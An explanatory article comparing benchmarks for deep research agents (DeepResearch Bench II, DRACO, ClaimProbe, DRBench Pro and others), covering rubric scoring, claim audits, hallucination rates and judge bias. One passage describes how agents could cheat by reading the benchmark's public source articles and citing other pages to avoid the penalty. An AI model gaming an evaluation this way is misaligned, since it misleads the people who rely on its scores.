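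The two kinds of criteria may not be equally hard, so this result does not mean that agents reason better than they search. A recall criterion often requires one specific fact or figure that the article's author chose to include. An analysis criterion may concern a broader conclusion, which an agent can reach from other evidence or already know from its training. For example, a report on the council's buses might correctly conclude that winter range is the main obstacle while missing most of the figures an expert would cite.

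The best agents now score above 50% on *DeepResearch Bench II*. The top score is 56.1%, on a leaderboard run by Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models. Mercor's version uses 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria, slightly fewer than the original. The official leaderboard of 14 September 2026 lists only older agents, led by OpenAI's o3 agent with 43.00.

That agent scored 45.40 in the original study. The official leaderboard now uses GPT-5.5 as its judge and scores only the text of the published reports. All five agents on it scored two to five points lower than in the original study. The table above therefore probably understates how much agents improved between January and September.

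Agents could also cheat, because the expert articles are on the public web. Each task includes an instruction not to consult its source article, and the official scoring penalises a report for relying on a sentence that cites that article. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions did not fully keep agents away from the articles. An agent that read the article but cited something else would escape the penalty.

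### One agent, three scales

LongCat's agent scored 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench, 51.35 on DeepResearch Bench II and 79.83 on ResearchRubrics. The benchmarks use different scales, so the higher ResearchRubrics score doesn't necessarily mean the agent did better on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | LongCat's score | What a score of 50 means | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55.25 | The same overall mark as the reference report | GPT-5.5 |
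| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.35 | Half of the criteria met | GPT-5.5 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.83 | Half of the available points, after penalties | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

LongCat's RACE score of 55.25 means that its reports earned about 23% more marks than the references, close to the most that the formula allows against a good reference. Its score of 51.35 means that almost half of the required content was missing or wrong.

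The size of a lead is just as hard to compare. LongCat's agent beat the best of the three commercial agents by 0.30, 3.17 and 5.62 points respectively, or about 1% more marks, 7% more criteria and 8% more points. The agents' order also changes, with ChatGPT's agent ahead of Claude's on DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics but behind it on DeepResearch Bench II.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* also averages these benchmarks with one of the team's own, though it warns that their scales and methods differ. In such an average, the benchmark with the widest spread of scores most influences the agents' ranking. The four agents' scores span 15 points on ResearchRubrics but only 5 on DeepResearch Bench.

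### Variants: fixed items and real requests

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the same 101 items to every report. Some items check whether a required component is present wherever the report needs it (coverage), and others check how well the report handles it (quality). Fixed items make it easier to compare an agent's strengths across the benchmark's 50 tasks, but they cannot include the facts that a particular report needs. Specialists therefore also write guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report should contain.

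To find out which parts help, Han and colleagues had experts rate 45 reports and compared the ratings with those of five LLM judges. They gave the judges more help at each step.

| What the judge receives | Pearson correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request for an overall assessment | 0.64 | 66% |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.67 | 80% |
| The 101 items added | 0.62 | 78% |
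| Expert guidance added | 0.75 | 84% |

The guidance brought the judges closer to the experts, but breaking the dimensions into detailed items did not. The five judges also agreed with each other most when they had the guidance. A long checklist may therefore be of little use if the judge does not know what a correct answer looks like, which supports putting answers into the criteria, as DeepResearch Bench II does.

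*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, takes its 100 tasks from requests that people sent to the company's own agent, starting with those where the user reacted badly to an answer. A model removes personal details and makes each request more specific, often by adding a time period, a comparison or a role for the user. The tasks are closer to real use than invented ones, but tidier than what people type.

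Twenty-six specialists helped develop the 3,934 criteria, with assistance from a language model. Of these, 415 have negative weights, as low as −500 for dangerous medical advice. A single dangerous recommendation can therefore cancel all the other points a report earns, but scores cannot fall below zero, so the penalty does not affect the scores on other tasks.

When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, ahead of Gemini's with 59.0%. The same Perplexity reports scored 50.4% under GPT-5.2 and 75.5% under Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's marking was very consistent, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when it marked the reports five times, even though it scored Perplexity 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 did.

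*DRACO* describes the ranking as stable across judges, which is true of the top four systems. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent scores 5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini is the judge, but 9 points lower when the judge is another Claude model.

### Does a checklist punish a good but unexpected report?

A checklist reflects what its writers expected to read. Suppose the council would do best to lease its buses, so that the leasing company bears the risk of worn-out batteries. A report that recommends leasing might lose points for leaving out the purchase price. If no criterion mentions leasing, the report also gets no credit for its main idea.

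Sharma and colleagues make a similar objection to ReportBench, a benchmark that compares reports with published surveys. They argue that it favours copying the survey over "divergent but valid answers". Their own criteria allow more variation, because the judge is told that the examples in a criterion are not a complete list. A report can therefore meet the social media criterion with five areas of society that the examples don't include.

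DeepResearch Bench II is more vulnerable, because its criteria often specify a single fact or conclusion, which makes them easy to mark but strict. If a criterion gives the winter range of a bus as 160 km, a report that cites a newer study's figure of 175 km will probably fail it, even if the newer figure is better.

A short list of basic requirements can plausibly include only what any competent report needs, such as the total cost, which the council has to know whether it buys or leases. That is less convincing for 53 facts that all come from one article, even though the specialists who reviewed DeepResearch Bench II were told to look for criteria that were true but not essential. Li and colleagues describe the low scores as a gap between agents and human experts, but the source article meets at least 90% of the recall and analysis criteria by design. They did not test how a second expert's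 article on the same question would score. If it met only 60% of the criteria, an agent's 50% would look much better.

Other benchmarks reduce the problem. *DRACO* keeps only tasks on which several experts would agree about what makes a good answer, although this excludes the questions where unexpected answers are most likely. *RubricAtlas* combines the requirements of many expert reports, so one author's choices matter less. Huang and colleagues arrange their criteria as a tree, which shows whether a report lost its points in one direction or in many but does not remove the problem.

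The objection matters less when comparing agents over a whole benchmark. If all of them depart from the expected answer about equally often, they lose similar numbers of points and their ranking hardly changes. An agent that regularly takes an unusual approach would still lose more points than the others. A low score on a single report could mean either that the report is poor or that it takes a different approach from the one expected, and someone has to read it to find out which.

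## ClaimProbe: checking facts one by one for omission and support

A report scored against a checklist may lose no points for ten invented figures if no criterion mentions them. In a claim-level audit, an auditor, usually a language model, splits the report itself into atomic claims and looks for the evidence behind each one. The auditor also checks the report against a list of required facts and notes which are missing.

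### Recall and precision

Such an audit produces two main figures. *Precision* is the share of the report's claims that the evidence supports. *Recall* is the share of the necessary facts that the report contains, so it measures coverage. Suppose the council's agent has collected pages containing ten facts the council needs, and two writers each turn those pages into a report.

| | Claims made | Claims supported | Necessary facts included | Precision | Recall |
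|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report C | 5 | 5 | 2 of 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Report D | 20 | 12 | 9 of 10 | 60% | 90% |

Report C wouldn't mislead anyone, but it leaves out most of what the council needs. Report D includes nearly all of it, but eight of its 20 claims are unsupported and look just like the other twelve.

Real reports can be as lopsided as Report C. *ReportBench* (2025) had agents write academic surveys and compared them with published ones. In the reports from OpenAI's agent, 78.87% of the cited statements matched their sources, but the reports cited only 3.3% of the works in the published surveys. The second figure is low partly because OpenAI's reports cited only about ten works each, while the averages imply roughly 115 per published survey. Even a perfect choice of ten would have reached only about 9%.

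One of the method's two origins is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023 and which made this kind of precision popular. They split biographies written by language models into atomic facts, checked each fact against Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. Like citation precision, FActScore did not measure omissions.

Recall comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since 2003, TREC has used *nuggets*, which are facts that a good answer should contain. Assessors labelled each nugget vital or acceptable, and only vital nuggets counted towards recall. In 2024, TREC evaluated answers that language models had written from retrieved documents. Language models also drafted the nuggets and checked whether the answers contained them. This automatic scoring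 ranked systems much as human assessors did, but agreed with them less well on individual topics. The answers were at most 400 words long, far shorter than a deep research report.

### What ClaimProbe measures

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduced ClaimProbe, which applies both ideas to deep research. It compares a report with the evidence the agent retrieved and measures hallucination, misattribution, citation hygiene and necessary-fact recall. An imagined audit of four claims shows how the faults differ. A, B and C are pages the council's agent collected.

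| Claim in the report | Cites | Supported by | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus covers about 160 km at −10 °C | A | A | None |
| Eleven routes need more than 160 km a day | B | C | Misattribution |
| A charger at the terminus needs a ten-minute stop | Nothing | B | Missing citation (hygiene) |
| Batteries last twenty years | A | Nothing | Hallucination |

Suppose page C also explains that the depot's electricity connection can charge only thirty buses a night, and the report leaves this out. If the council needs that fact, the omission lowers necessary-fact recall. A fact that the agent never found would not lower it, because recall is measured against the evidence the agent retrieved. ClaimProbe therefore measures how well an agent uses that evidence, and a poor search can go undetected.

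Haque and colleagues found similar faults in real financial reports. One report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and cited the authority's page, which gives the date as 3 November. Another correctly put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web address that had never existed. Overall, Haque and colleagues could not verify 10% to 20% of claims from their citations.

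The results of any such audit depend on how the auditor splits the text into claims. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, requires each claim to make sense on its own and keep its important qualifiers. For example, "An electric bus loses a third of its range" is misleading without "at −10 °C". *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, notes that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim. When a later paragraph repeats the claim without a citation, the auditor checks whether an already verified claim implies it, so that the report does not lose marks for summarizing its own findings.

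Wu's main finding in ClaimProbe is that strong deep research systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stay stable. The bus rubric from the first section shows how a rubric could miss an omission. One criterion requires an explanation of why cold weather reduces range, and a report can meet it without mentioning that eleven routes are too long for the buses. Criteria that contain the answer, like those in DeepResearch Bench II, should catch more omissions.

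Rubrics do catch many factual errors. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible mistakes, and had a judge score both versions. The judge failed to score the correct version higher in 13.2% of pairs with rubrics based on the question alone, and in 6.1% with rubrics based on retrieved evidence. However, a single wrong date would probably be harder to catch than several errors in one report.

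### Replacing only the writer

Wu then tested whether a different way of writing reports, ClaimWriter, would reduce these faults. ClaimWriter extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the question, then drafts each section from the facts, which are still linked to their sources. Wu replaced the report writers in three existing deep research frameworks with ClaimWriter and changed nothing else.

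Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. For example, a hallucination rate of 18% would fall to between 4% and 7%.

The original writers left out at least 17% to 41% of the necessary facts in the evidence. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so where it rose by a factor of 1.2, the original writer had included at most 83% of these facts, and where it rose by a factor of 1.7, at most 59%.

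There are two reasons for caution. First, Wu designed both the audit and the writer, and ClaimWriter builds reports from source-linked facts, which are close to what ClaimProbe counts. An audit by another team would be a stronger test. Second, Wu reports that the overall quality of the reports stayed largely the same. This could mean either that the extra facts did not make the reports worse to read or that the quality score is insensitive, which is a complaint Wu makes about rubrics.

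Keeping facts linked to their sources also makes a report easier to update. If the price of diesel changes after the council gets its report, only the passages that depend on that price need rewriting. In Wu's tests, ClaimWriter carried changed facts into the revised report more often than other update methods did, and it used fewer resources relative to the result.

### Omissions that begin in the search

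An examiner can measure the search separately by ignoring the written report. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue that finding and combining information is what defines deep research, and that writing it up is a separate task. Their benchmark, LiveDRBench, scores a list of claims.

ClaimProbe's 100 tasks concern science and world events. One asks for every animated film, excluding anime, that runs for 80 to 85 minutes and has a critics' rating of at least 95%. To create tasks with known answers, the team worked backwards from existing datasets. A claim can have subclaims that serve as its evidence. In a question about a flight, for example, these include the time and runway of each landing attempt. The agent gets no credit for a claim if the claim is wrong or if all its subclaims are wrong.

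| Agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.482 | 0.319 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.339 | 0.235 |

All three agents had lower recall than precision. The best agent missed almost half of the expected claims, even before considering the quality of the writing. Recall is more meaningful here than for an open question, because a list of films has a complete answer. But this also makes the tasks less like the council's question, for which nobody can write a complete list.

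Later results are not clearly better. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a method that lets an agent withdraw conclusions it adopted too early. With GPT-5.4, the method reached 35.6% recall on LiveDRBench. This is below the OpenAI agent's 2025 figure, but the two studies tested differently designed systems and may not have matched claims the same way.

### Unsupported and one-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited both deep research agents and AI search engines, which give shorter answers. Its eight measures come from faults that users identified in an earlier study. Its software splits each answer into statements and fills in two grids. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, much like the two middle columns of the bus table above. In that table, one of the three citations is accurate, and one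 of the four claims has no support in any source.

Citation accuracy in the real audit ranged from 40% to 80%. The share of statements without support in any listed source was 74.6% for You.com's deep research agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with FACT, in which 90% of Perplexity's citations passed. FACT ignores statements without citations, and the two tests used different questions and judges, but the gap is still very wide. Measurement error may explain some of it. On 100 examples, the judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts. The software also failed to open about 15% of the web addresses, so statements that relied on those pages may have looked unsupported.

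DeepTRACE also tests for balance. It includes debate questions whose wording leans towards one answer, and the judge labels each statement in the reply as for, against or neutral. A reply counts as one-sided unless it has statements both for and against. The test is lenient, since one sentence of objection is enough to pass. GPT-5's deep research agent still failed it on 54.7% of the debate questions, You.com's on 63.1% and Copilot's on 94.8%.

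Checking each claim for support would not reveal that an answer is one-sided. If the council asked why electric buses are a mistake, an agent could answer with ten accurate, well-cited facts against them and none in their favour. On some questions, though, the evidence points one way, and a one-sided answer may be the right one.

### A judge that can search

An unsupported claim may still be true. *AgenticFinBench* therefore audits claims in two stages. The auditor first checks whether the full record of the agent's work supports a claim and, if it does not, looks for outside evidence. The claim counts as a hallucination only if that evidence contradicts it. If the auditor had counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms. *ReportBench* similarly found that 95.83% of the uncited statements from OpenAI's agent were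 correct, while a smaller share of cited statements matched their sources.

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for the opposite mistake of trusting a claim just because its cited page supports it. They argue that a judge needs abilities similar to those of the agent it judges, including web search.

In DREAM, an agent researches the question before anyone scores the report. It turns the essential facts it finds into yes-or-no questions, and a language model uses these to check the report's coverage. For the bus report, one question might be whether it mentions that a national subsidy has ended. To test whether claims are true, DREAM writes neutral search queries about them and ignores the report's own citations. A separate citation score is the harmonic mean of the share of checkable claims that have citations and the share of cited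 claims that their sources support. If 80% of checkable claims have citations and the sources support 60% of those claims, the score is 69%.

The team tested this on 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. For each question, it generated one report with information from December 2025 and two that simulated knowledge from January 2025 and January 2024. RACE's average comprehensiveness score was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for those 11 months out of date, but DREAM's coverage score fell as the information got older. RACE's judge could hardly have accounted for recent events that were in neither its training data nor the criteria it had written.

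Search also improved the questions. Human raters gave DREAM's coverage questions 0.91 out of 1 for how easily a judge could verify them, compared with 0.73 for questions from a language model without search. These ratings show that people found the questions sensible, but not that experts would give the reports the same marks as the judge. A judge that searches may also find the same misleading page that the agent found, and its checklist changes as the web changes, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

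Human experts can't reliably settle the doubtful cases either. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims from deep research reports without assistance. The researchers already knew the correct verdicts for some of these claims, and the specialists got only 60.8% of those right. *DeepFact* therefore treats human verdicts as open to revision.

### What counting claims misses

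Counting claims gives each one the same weight. Suppose a bus report includes 29 of 30 necessary facts but omits one about the depot's electricity connection that rules out the whole plan. Its recall is still 97%. TREC's vital nuggets and ClaimProbe's necessary facts exclude trivia, but somebody still has to decide which facts are necessary, and a decisive fact on the list may count no more than a useful one.

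An argument can also fail even though every claim in it is true. For example, a report might correctly state that electric buses cost more to buy and that the city's budget is tight, then conclude that the city should keep its diesel buses. That conclusion does not follow if electric buses cost less over twelve years. *ReportLogic* (2026) examines the reasoning in reports, including whether explicit support leads to the conclusions. It found that ordinary LLM judges often respond to superficial features such as length, so asking a judge whether an argument is sound is not reliable by itself.

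Synthesis creates the opposite problem. As with FACT, a conclusion that combines two pages may have no support on either page alone, so an audit may penalise a report for its best sentence. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which audits the agent's intermediate steps as well as the report, partly allows for this. When no document supports an intermediate claim, the judge compares it with the ten most similar claims from earlier steps and can accept it as a reasonable inference. This helps with short chains of reasoning, but the judge must decide what counts as reasonable, and counting claims was supposed to avoid that sort of judgement.

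## DRBench Pro: measuring breadth and depth of coverage on a tree of knowledge

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues arrange the criteria in a tree, which lets them score breadth and chain depth separately. A flat checklist, like those of ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II, can give the same score to a report that touches on every part of a question and to one that covers a single part in depth.

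One DRBench Pro task concerns the career of Lew Grade, a British television and film producer. Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had similar overall scores on it, 40.3% and 38.8%, but Grok's report got 54% for breadth and 30% for depth, while Perplexity's got 27% for breadth and 55% for depth.

### From Wikipedia links to hidden criteria

Each tree starts from a Wikipedia article, called the root. There are 48 roots, two for each of 24 subject areas. They include articles on the Cunard Line, the Taiping Rebellion and roguelikes (computer games in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon).

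A program follows links from the root article to other articles up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 keeps 50 links from the root and up to five from each later article, or about 1,500 links per tree. A branch is one article linked from the root and all the articles reached through it. Claude then picks three groups of ten branches from each tree so that the branches in each group suit a common research question. Each group becomes one task, for a total of 144 tasks.

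For each task, Claude writes a question about the root that reflects the themes of the ten branches without naming the articles in them. The roguelike question, for instance, asks how the genre formed around 1980 and how the hardware of the time shaped it. Huang and colleagues compared 24 of the questions with the 7,385 article titles behind them and found that the questions revealed only eight of the titles.

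Finally, Claude writes one criterion for every link, using text from the two linked articles. The agent sees only the question. One chain in the roguelike task has three criteria:

1. The 1980 game *Rogue* is the forerunner of the genre and gave it its name.
2. In *Rogue*, a character that loses all its health is dead.
3. Players can get around permanent death by restoring a saved file, which counts as cheating.

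A report by OpenAI's o3 agent met all three criteria but missed another, about the "seed" values from which a game can generate a very large world.

An average task has 306 criteria: 10 for the first step, 50 for the second and 246 for the third. The whole benchmark has 44,102. As in DeepResearch Bench II, the criteria contain the answers, but building them takes far less human work. All 48 trees cost about $1,600 in model calls.

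In *DR-Arena*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had already built trees of information from the web to set tasks that call for deeper reasoning or wider coverage. DRBench Pro also uses its tree to calculate the score.

### How the tree turns into two scores

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and only "satisfied" counts. Let *x* be 1 if the report meets the criterion for a link and 0 if it does not. For the last link in a chain, the breadth *B* and the depth *D* both equal *x*. For every earlier link,

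*B* = *βx* + (1 − *β*)*m*

*D* = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*d*[*η* + (1 − *η*)*x*]

Here *m* is the average breadth of the links that come next, and *d* is a ranked average of their depths. A ranked average is a weighted average in which the highest value has weight 1, the second highest *ρ*, the third *ρ*² and so on. Huang and colleagues set *β* = 0.60, *α* = 0.25, *η* = 0.75 and *ρ* = 0.50.

With these values, 60% of a link's breadth score comes from its own criterion and 40% from what follows it. For depth, 25% comes from its own criterion and 75% from what follows it, but the latter part is reduced by a quarter if the report misses the link itself.

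The whole report's breadth is the plain average over the ten branches. Its depth is the ranked average, so the best-developed branches count most. Overall coverage is √(breadth × depth), which is low if either is low.

Suppose a small tree for the council's bus question has three branches (range, cost and air quality), and each is a single chain of three facts. Report E gives the first fact in every branch, and Report F gives all three facts about range and nothing else. Both reports meet three of the nine criteria.

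In Report E, the second and third links of each branch score 0, so each branch has a breadth of 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60 and a depth of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. All three branches are alike, so the report gets the same values. In Report F, the range branch scores 1 for both breadth and depth, and the other two branches score 0. The report's breadth is 1/3, and its depth is (1 + 0 + 0) / (1 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.57.

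| | Flat coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report E (first fact in each branch) | 33% | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| Report F (whole range branch) | 33% | 33% | 57% | 44% |

Under these formulas, the ten first-step criteria in a full-sized tree determine 60% of the breadth score, although they make up only 3% of all criteria. A report that met only those ten would get the same scores as Report E, and its 39% overall would be higher than the scores of four of the sixteen agents in the study. An agent has no way to identify those ten facts in advance, but a few of the judge's verdicts can still change the score a lot.

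The penalty for gaps is also mild, so reaching the end of a chain matters more than covering every step on the way. If a report gives the first and third facts in a chain but skips the second, the branch gets a depth of 0.67. If it gives the first two and stops there, the branch gets 0.44.

Breadth and depth percentages are not directly comparable either. In a task with ten branches, a report that covered one branch completely and ignored the other nine would score 10% for breadth and 50% for depth. All sixteen agents scored higher on depth than on breadth, but this is at least partly a result of the ranked average and doesn't show that agents are better at depth than at breadth.

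### Results for sixteen agents

Three of the agents are dedicated research products, and six are language models that use their provider's web search. The other seven are models in a set-up that Huang and colleagues built, which searches only a fixed copy of the English Wikipedia from July 2026.

| Agent | Search | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Provider's | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 |
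| Grok 4.5 | Provider's | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | Research product | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Wikipedia | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Provider's | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Research product | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Provider's | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 |
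| GLM 5.2 | Wikipedia | 45.34 | 44.61 | 47.09 | 1,599 |
| MiniMax M3 | Wikipedia | 45.34 | 44.34 | 47.55 | 1,995 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Provider's | 44.76 | 40.86 | 50.24 | 3,049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Wikipedia | 42.63 | 41.42 | 45.04 | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Wikipedia | 39.22 | 36.96 | 43.03 | 1,380 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Provider's | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 | 3,091 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Wikipedia | 36.10 | 35.37 | 37.94 | 859 |
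| Qwen Deep Research | Research product | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wikipedia | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 | 630 |

Claude Opus 5 came first for both breadth and depth and led in 23 of the 24 subject areas. Below it, the order depended on the measure. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, for example, was third for depth but eleventh for breadth.

Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53 with its provider's web search and 47.94 in the Wikipedia set-up, where its reports were shorter. Breadth rose by 15.5 points and depth by 6.3. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two set-ups explore a subject differently. That is plausible, since the Wikipedia set-up makes the model split every question into three separate parts and then check once for gaps. But it also searches Wikipedia, which is where the criteria come from. The comparison changes both the procedure and the source, so it can't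 show how much each contributed.

An agent can also score well without being restricted to Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 24 tasks in LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source agent that searches the open web. It scored 57.11, compared with 45.43 for the same model in the Wikipedia set-up and 58.70 for Claude Opus 5 on those tasks. It also ran about 134 searches per task instead of 10 and wrote reports five times as long. A score on this benchmark therefore depends on the model's search tools and budget as well as the model itself.

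### What agents find and then leave out

Huang and colleagues also scored the material that each of the seven models in the Wikipedia set-up had retrieved on 24 tasks, using the same criteria as for the reports. The reports did not fully satisfy 47% of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully satisfied.

Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved material with a breadth of 52.9%, slightly more than the 49.4% of the larger Qwen3.8 Max. Yet its reports had a breadth of only 33.8%, against 44.4% for Qwen3.8 Max. Its weakness was in writing up what it had found, though someone who saw only the reports might conclude that it was bad at searching.

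The losses were greatest far from the root. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the first-step facts it had found, 63% of the second-step facts and 46% of the third-step facts. Qwen3.7 Plus kept 66%, 29% and 16%. ClaimProbe also found that report writers drop much of the evidence, but it counted only facts that a report needs. Many of DRBench Pro's third-step facts are details a sensible writer might leave out on purpose, so the 47% is not purely a measure of failure.

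### Do longer reports simply score higher?

The seven models in the Wikipedia set-up rank in the same order by report length as by overall coverage, apart from a tie between GLM and MiniMax. The pattern is much weaker across different set-ups. Grok came second with reports of about 1,700 words, while Perplexity came sixth with reports averaging 9,000 words.

To test the effect of length, Huang and colleagues ran the seven models again on 24 tasks and asked for reports of 1,200 words.

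| Model | Original score | Score with target | Original words | Words with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.11 | 43.31 | 2,252 | 1,198 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.16 | 44.30 | 1,622 | 1,496 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.13 | 41.94 | 1,899 | 1,350 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.20 | 38.19 | 1,448 | 1,225 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.86 | 38.07 | 1,308 | 1,239 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 35.82 | 33.41 | 878 | 1,163 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.09 | 34.01 | 643 | 1,035 |

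The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 17.0 to 10.9 points, which suggests that length accounts for about a third of the original gap. Qwen3.8 Max lost its lead to GLM, but GLM overshot the target by 25%. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of its score with 53% of the words, so much of its original text added little to its score.

Some of the changes are hard to attribute to length. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote more but scored lower, while DeepSeek V4 Flash lost five points after cutting only 15% of its words. The models repeated the whole investigation, not just the writing, so run-to-run variance probably explains some of these changes.

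Other studies also find that length helps when it brings in new content. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models gave concise, ordinary or detailed answers to the same medical cases, and both scored higher as their answers grew longer. By contrast, *RubricAtlas* reports that padding produced no detectable increase in its scores. Sharma and colleagues partly attribute the weak correlation in ResearchRubrics to richer content.

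This makes the advantage of long reports less suspicious, but it doesn't make them better for the reader. DRBench Pro doesn't penalize length, whereas a council that has to read 7,000 words to find the five facts it needs might prefer a shorter report with lower coverage.

### Checks against human judgment

Huang and colleagues asked experts to rate 72 reports that six agents wrote on 12 tasks. Three experts rated each report from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, without knowing which agent had written it. The table shows how well different ways of scoring the same verdicts matched the experts' ranking of the six reports on each task.

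| Overall score | Average Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth combined | 0.833 |
| Average of the coverage at each of the three steps | 0.718 |
| Flat coverage | 0.597 |

The tree clearly improves on flat coverage, but about half of the improvement comes from a much simpler change, stopping the third-step criteria from outnumbering all the others. A simpler method also achieves much of the result for breadth alone. A version that used only the ten first-step criteria reached 0.714, compared with 0.777 for the full formula. The roughly 300 remaining criteria contribute much more to the depth score than to breadth. With only 12 tasks, small differences between these figures are uncertain.

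The individual verdicts are fairly reliable. On 3,695 criteria from 12 reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.893 against human markers, or 0.806 when partial credit counted as a separate mark. No judge in ResearchRubrics came close to 0.893, which is further evidence for using criteria that spell out the expected fact.

Huang and colleagues chose the four parameters themselves, so they raised and lowered each in turn to see whether the agents' ranking depended on the exact values. Within the range tested, the ranking hardly changed, with a Spearman's rho of at least 0.976 against the original order. At most two of the 120 pairs of agents swapped places with a gap of more than half a point both before and after the change.

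### Claude built the test that Claude won

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the links, grouped the branches and wrote the questions and criteria. Claude Opus 5 came first by six points. A model might do well on a test written by a closely related model because both make similar judgments about what matters in a subject.

There is good evidence for such an effect. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for translation and then mark the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first when results were averaged over four languages. The bias was smaller when the translations were marked with an independent measure, so writing the test and marking it both contributed. In DRBench Pro, a Gemini model does the marking, which removes that part of any advantage for Claude.

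*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding. A model's score relative to other models was on average 0.103 higher on a mathematics test it had built itself than on a human-made one, and 0.058 higher for language understanding. Most of this bias came from wrong answers in the answer key, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. DRBench Pro should have less of this problem, since its answers come from Wikipedia. The choice of questions had a smaller effect in that study, but Claude makes that choice in DRBench Pro.

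To check, Huang and colleagues used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to build new trees, questions and criteria from the same roots. They then compared four agents on ten tasks.

| Agent | Score on Claude's version | Score on Kimi's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.84 | 40.20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.25 | 37.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.65 | 34.21 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.09 | 25.84 |

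The order stayed the same, but Claude's lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude's average rank among the four worsened from 1.2 to 1.8, barely ahead of Grok's 1.9. Part of the lead may have come from the builder, although ten tasks are too few to say how much. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias in their own tests by combining the work of several builders, and DRBench Pro could do the same.

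All four agents also scored 12 to 18 points lower on Kimi's version. Scores therefore depend heavily on which facts the builder selected, and a score of 57% doesn't mean that a report contains 57% of what there is to know about a subject.

### Do Wikipedia links show what matters?

Editors add links for many reasons, and readers rarely click most of them. *What Makes a Link Successful on Wikipedia?* (2016) found that only about 4% of links get more than ten clicks a month. *Improving Website Hyperlink Structure Using Server Logs* (2015) found that editors added 800,000 links to the English Wikipedia in February 2015, and that readers did not click 66% of them at all in March. Clicks are also an imperfect guide to a fact's importance, since a reader may understand the fact without following its link. But these figures make it hard to treat a link as evidence that a fact is important.

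Claude filters the links, which should remove the most trivial ones. But after the first step, it receives only the article it is expanding and that article's links, without the root or the final question, which doesn't exist yet, so it can only choose links that suit the current article. A tree about electric buses might go from the bus to its battery, from the battery to lithium, and from lithium to its use in medicine. Each step is reasonable, but lithium's medical use is irrelevant to the council. Third-step criteria make up 80% of the benchmark, so this problem could affect a large share of it.

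Like any checklist, the tree can also leave out important facts, such as those that appear only in a court record or a new study.

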